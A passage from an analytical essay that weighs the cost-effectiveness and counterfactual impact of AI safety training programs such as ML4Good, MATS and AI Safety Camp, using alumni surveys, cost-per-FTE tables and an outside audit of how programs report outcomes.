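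Three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities, that is, on making AI systems more powerful. MATS's statistics include only one of them (1.4 percent, or one person in 72) because the other two first answered in September 2024, too late to be counted. According to the job descriptions MATS quotes, two worked on pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, and one of them also worked on alignment there. The third worked with start-ups meant to improve AI safety, which is hardly capabilities work in the usual sense. The small number is somewhat reassuring, but someone who had left safety work for capabilities might be less inclined to fill in a form from MATS.

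Alumni were mostly positive about what MATS had done for them. Nearly four in five said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it, though "possibly" is a weak claim. A few were critical. One said MATS had left them feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, and had slowed their involvement.

MATS's newer figures cover more people but come with less explanation. In 2025 MATS reported that 80 percent of those who had graduated before that year worked on AI safety or security. By late 2026 it reported 75 percent for those who had graduated before 2026. The fall may simply reflect a larger share of recent graduates, who have had less time to find a job. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 78 percent from 2024, because "safety or security" is broader than alignment.

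These percentages are high, but they are weak evidence of how much MATS itself adds. If a program can choose the best one in twenty from a large pool of committed applicants, many of the people it chooses will succeed whatever the program does.

### Which come before ML4Good and which after

BlueDot's courses come before ML4Good, which gives one as an example of the first step it expects of applicants. In 2022 BlueDot admitted people with no career plans and made offers to about three in four applicants, a far larger share than at ML4Good.

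AI Safety Camp can come before or after ML4Good. To join a team, applicants have to convince one project lead that they would be useful, and the camp has recruited people from fields such as law and hardware design who were fairly new to AI safety. It suits someone who cannot take eight days off work for ML4Good. It would also suit someone who has just finished ML4Good, where projects get only a day or two, and wants to spend three months on a longer one. Leading a team requires research experience, so for most people that comes later still.

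MATS normally comes after ML4Good. It expects applicants to know the arguments about AI risk already, and suggests ARENA or ML4Good as ways to build technical skills. It also says that mentors look for evidence of strong research, such as publications or open-source projects, and participants can't produce much of that in ML4Good's eight days. According to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, a comment by someone involved in choosing MATS mentors, a growing number of mentors care mainly about skill in carrying out research, usually in machine learning, rather than knowledge of AI safety strategy. ML4Good spends about half its technical course on the broader questions. Someone who leaves it hoping for a technical place at MATS will therefore usually need something more first, such as an AI Safety Camp project or ARENA, which does not consider itself entry-level either.

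The gap may be smaller in governance. For its policy track, MATS looks for strong writing, knowledge of how government works and enough technical understanding to deal with AI systems. An experienced civil servant already has the first two, and an ML4Good governance camp could help with the third.

People do not always take the programs in this order. MATS says applicants need no previous experience in AI safety, so a strong researcher can skip the earlier stages. One respondent to the 2024 survey was working on an AI Safety Camp project after MATS. Another did ARENA after MATS, learned more machine learning there, and would have preferred to do MATS a year later.

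## Whether short bootcamps move people into AI safety careers

EffiSciences cut MLAB's three weeks to ten days partly because Dana and colleagues believed that most of a bootcamp's impact came from getting people started in AI safety, and less from teaching them a lot of machine learning. They wanted participants to realize they could be doing meaningful work in the field within two years. Technical learning could continue afterwards in study groups and hackathons.

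Someone who attended ML4Good's French camp in 2025 wrote in a comment on *My experience at ML4Good AI safety bootcamp* that they had left with a step-by-step plan for contributing to AI safety, which they had lacked before. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* makes a similar point about mid-career professionals, that a grant can pay for a career change but "something else has to spark it." If people lack that spark, an eight-day camp could be enough to move them into the field.

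### The 2023 estimate and what it implies about cost

In June 2023, EffiSciences reported that 36 people had attended its two French camps and that it considered 16 of them (44 percent) "highly involved" in AI safety. It estimated that the camps would lead these people to do 7.4 full-time equivalents (FTE) of additional AI safety work in the coming months, as much as 7.4 people working full-time. That averages a little under half an FTE for each of the 16, either because they worked part-time or because EffiSciences gave the camps only part of the credit.

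EffiSciences counted studying, writing blog posts and helping to teach courses as involvement, along with internships, policy work and places at MATS. A student who spent half the week learning more machine learning could therefore add to the total without being any closer to a job. The estimate was also a forecast covering only some months, made by people who had run the camps. But it left out the camps that EffiSciences had helped other groups to start.

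The bootcamps looked much more cost-effective than the team's other programs. They cost about €2,000 for each person who became highly involved, compared with €4,000 for two hackathons, which attracted about 150 students, cost about €12,000 in total and produced three highly involved people. But someone who gives up ten days for AI safety is probably already keener than someone who attends a hackathon, so the camps would have done better even if both events had the same effect.

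Thirty-six places at €900 cost €32,400, or about €4,400 per FTE. The table also shows the cost per FTE using ML4Good's more recent cost of about €1,500 per place, and using a cost that includes permanent staff. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, says ML4Good reaches about 250 people a year. If the two permanent employees together cost €100,000 a year, which is only a guess, they add €400 per place.

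| Cost per FTE | €900 per place | €1,500 per place | €1,900 per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate of 7.4 FTE is right | €4,400 | €7,300 | €9,200 |
| Half of that work would have happened anyway | €8,800 | €14,600 | €18,500 |

EffiSciences had already tried to subtract what people would have done without the camp. The second row shows the result if it subtracted too little, an easy mistake when judging your own program. How long people keep working in the field also matters. If they all stopped after six months, €4,400 would have bought half a year of work.

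These figures exclude participants' time and the travel they pay for themselves, and may exclude much of the work of EffiSciences' roughly 20 volunteers. They also exclude later training, which can cost far more than the camp. The stipend alone for a MATS fellowship is several times the cost of an ML4Good place.

The 2023 success rate also probably no longer holds, because ML4Good now recruits much more widely than EffiSciences did and prefers people with work experience. At the old rate, 250 participants would produce about 110 highly involved people and 51 FTE every year. In its call for the spring 2026 camps, ML4Good says alumni have gone to the UK's AI Security Institute, the European Commission and MATS, among other places, but does not say how many went to each.

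### Would they have entered the field anyway?

ML4Good looks for people who have already taken a first step towards AI safety and interviews them about their motivation. Many of them will do well whether or not they attend. For example, the project manager who went to the Lyon camp had already read a book by 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, and found the camp on its job board, according to *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp*. But plenty of people read about a career and never pursue it, so measuring a camp's effect requires following similar people who did not attend.

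In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programs looked for studies of this kind. The specialist used AI to search what 17 talent programs had published, then checked every figure against the live page. The 17 included ARENA, AI Safety Camp, BlueDot and MATS, but not ML4Good.

| What the program had published | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Any comparison group, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
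| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to its headline figure | 2 |

The programs that discussed their counterfactual impact had only asked participants about it. They all score applicants, reject most of them and have their contact details, so they could also find out what happened to the people who nearly got in.

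The auditor criticized the better-funded programs most. BlueDot had raised $35 million and advertised that 25 percent of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months, but it didn't define such a role or give the number of graduates. BlueDot's 2024 study of its alignment course was more informative because it at least gave the numbers behind its percentages. AI Safety Camp, which had a small fraction of the money, was the only one of the 17 programs to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. A MATS staff member replied that the camp had probably done so because it was struggling to raise funds, and that MATS's main funder had investigated MATS in detail without publishing the results. The audit therefore shows how little information is public, though funders may know more.

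The auditor considered MATS one of the more open programs, but was concerned that 30% of alumni surveyed said they would have taken part without a stipend, since people who would do research unpaid are the most likely to enter the field anyway. The concern is fair, but people willing to work unpaid under a good mentor may not be able to find one on their own.

#### What the programs said in reply

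The MATS staff member said that MATS mainly tries to get strong people into AI safety faster, and does not aim for every hire to be one that would never have happened otherwise. Assigning places by lottery would also be difficult because mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows. The ultimate goal is to make the world safer from advanced AI, but nobody can observe that soon, and measures available sooner may mislead. For instance, researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback has been good for safety.

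This last objection justifies caution about how much any program reduces risk, but it is a much weaker reason not to test whether bootcamps move people into AI safety careers. The auditor suggested checking whether people work full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which LinkedIn profiles often show. MATS's claim about speed could similarly be tested by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants take to find their first role.

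ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing an impact assessment it had previously used in a funding application. ML4Good says the assessment gives the response rate of its alumni survey, tries to account for people who did not reply, and reports a full cost per outcome. That cost is a better starting point than the rough calculations above. ML4Good chose its outcome measures before it surveyed alumni, but not before the camps. It has no comparison group yet and says it will aim for one with its next cohort.

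Someone who has worked with ML4Good doubted that comparing accepted and rejected applicants would capture what matters most. They roughly estimated that the best three participants in a camp of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 together, and said that nobody like those three gets rejected. The auditor responded to this kind of argument by saying that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. A camp may therefore make more difference to the people it nearly rejected, even if each of them achieves less.

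The same disagreement affects EffiSciences' advice to concentrate on a few exceptionally able or motivated people who can be recognized in advance. If organizers can easily recognize these people, so can MATS and employers. The auditor also cited evidence that recognizing them is hard. When a senior researcher reviewed early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers, the two who had turned out strongest had been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average." This is one person's judgment, but it suggests that applicants just above and just below the cutoff differ very little, as a fair comparison between them requires.

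#### A comparison ML4Good could make

ML4Good interviews about 40 people for each camp and rejects about 20. Over a year of twelve camps, that makes about 240 accepted and 240 rejected applicants. If 30 percent of the accepted group and 20 percent of the rejected group later worked in AI safety, a comparison of the two groups would have about a 70 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A single camp would have far too few applicants for this comparison. Because the interviewers prefer motivated people, the comparison would still somewhat overstate the camp's effect unless ML4Good chose randomly among applicants near the cutoff.

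Comparisons without a lottery can work well when the data are good. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used US tax records to predict what people in job-training programs would have earned without the training. They checked their estimates against 37 randomized trials and found them about as accurate as the trials' own. They had records on every American adult, whereas ML4Good gets about 1,600 to 1,800 applications a year for its twelve camps. But ML4Good's forms and interviews cover how committed each applicant seemed and what they planned to do next, which tax records don't.

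### Whether there is room further on

A camp can inspire someone who then finds no way into the field. In 2023 Dana and colleagues called the existing pipelines "clogged" because many of the students they had trained could not find a first internship or program. Even top students on EffiSciences' university course could not find AI safety internships in France. EffiSciences planned to offer its own internships and had taken on one research intern.

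Research fellowships now have many more places, and the shortage of first placements has eased since 2023. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from these fellowships in 2026, eight to ten times the number who attend ML4Good in a year. Many of the fellowships still accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, and their graduates compete with each other for jobs, so some of the shortage has probably just moved from first placements to jobs.

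People who get a fellowship seem to stay in the field. One researcher reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, and estimated that about 80 percent now worked in AI safety. This was a quick judgment without a formal definition of AI safety work. The sample also included only the third to half of alumni who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention it. About 11 percent had gone on to another fellowship. The researcher thought this inefficient, but a second fellowship can be a sensible way to spend a few more months changing careers.

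ML4Good is not one of the nine, so the 80 percent figure doesn't show how many of its alumni reach a fellowship. The profiles suggest that few people go through the programs in sequence. Only 12.4 percent listed an earlier fellowship. Of the 218 MATS alumni, just nine had moved directly between MATS and AI Safety Camp, in either direction, and seven between MATS and ARENA. People may leave shorter programs off their profiles, but many fellows seem to come from outside the usual sequence, which weakens the case that a camp is a necessary step.

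Experienced professionals, whom ML4Good now wants to recruit, describe a difficult job market. *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* draws on interviews with 18 of them and seven people on the hiring side. One organization received 670 applications for one post. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Yet some posts stayed empty for months, and some employers preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire. Most of the professionals had come forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so people with frustrating experiences may be overrepresented.

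People involved in hiring said they were cautious because some candidates with impressive careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, and others could not talk about the experience on their own résumés. But five people who described how employers screen for values said the questions tested familiarity with the AI safety community, such as which events and programs a candidate had attended. A bootcamp could help an outsider answer these questions by giving them the vocabulary, some contacts and experience in a program that employers recognize. That may help the participant a great deal, but it adds less to the field if someone equally good would otherwise have got the job.

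The value of an additional candidate depends on the kind of job. Employers with 20 qualified candidates for one research post gain little from a twenty-first. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that most training programs select and produce researchers, which leaves too few people for advocacy and for running organizations. ML4Good's governance and strategy track is open to people who want those roles. The technical track looks harder to justify on these grounds. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS also recommended that training programs give people access to production codebases, and participants can't get much experience with those in eight days.

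A new organization can also create many jobs. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the AI safety organization he leads, would not exist without MATS. Such job creation is the best argument for ML4Good's planned bootcamp for founders, although founders are rare and new organizations need funding. *AI safety undervalues founders* also dismisses the worry that rapid recruitment would lower standards, because ARENA, MATS and grantmakers can still select strictly later. Strict selection protects those programs, but the people they reject have little to show for months of applications.

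ML4Good can avoid some of this competition by training people who already have useful jobs, as it did at the September seminar for senior professionals. Hernandez thinks political will and market incentives now hold AI safety back, and the participants didn't need new jobs to influence either. They were also new to AI safety, so they were less likely to have got involved on their own.

### Losing people after the camp

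EffiSciences' case for a short camp assumed that people would keep learning afterwards, but its follow-up study groups show how easily they stop. Most of the 20 students in these groups had been to a camp, yet the groups soon collapsed. The camp had given its alumni enough of a start to sign up, but not enough to keep the groups going.

Some of them may have continued in other ways, since EffiSciences still counted 16 highly involved alumni the following June. Regular in-person contact worked better. EffiSciences began weekly Friday meetings at a Paris university, with a talk, a discussion and time to work together, and attendance grew from a couple of people to about 15 in two months. Dana and colleagues recommended that future study groups set a minimum amount of work each week, meet weekly and have mentoring at least every three weeks.

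ML4Good cannot easily copy the Friday meetings, because its participants go home to different cities and often different countries. Participants who want weekly meetings can join an AI Safety Camp team, but they have to apply and find a project that needs them.

### Training people for AI companies

Technical bootcamps also teach skills that companies use to make AI more powerful. Redwood worried about this with MLAB, and a few fellowship alumni have gone on to do such work. The researcher who compiled the 647 profiles estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5 percent, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. That estimate and the count of three in the MATS survey could be too low for the same reason that the 80 percent could be too high.

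The risk from ML4Good's teaching is probably smaller. Building one small transformer with a teacher nearby doesn't make someone much more useful to an AI company, and participants in the governance track don't code at all. The camp could still influence which employer a capable programmer chooses, but its discussions of AI risk may well make participants more careful about taking a capabilities job.
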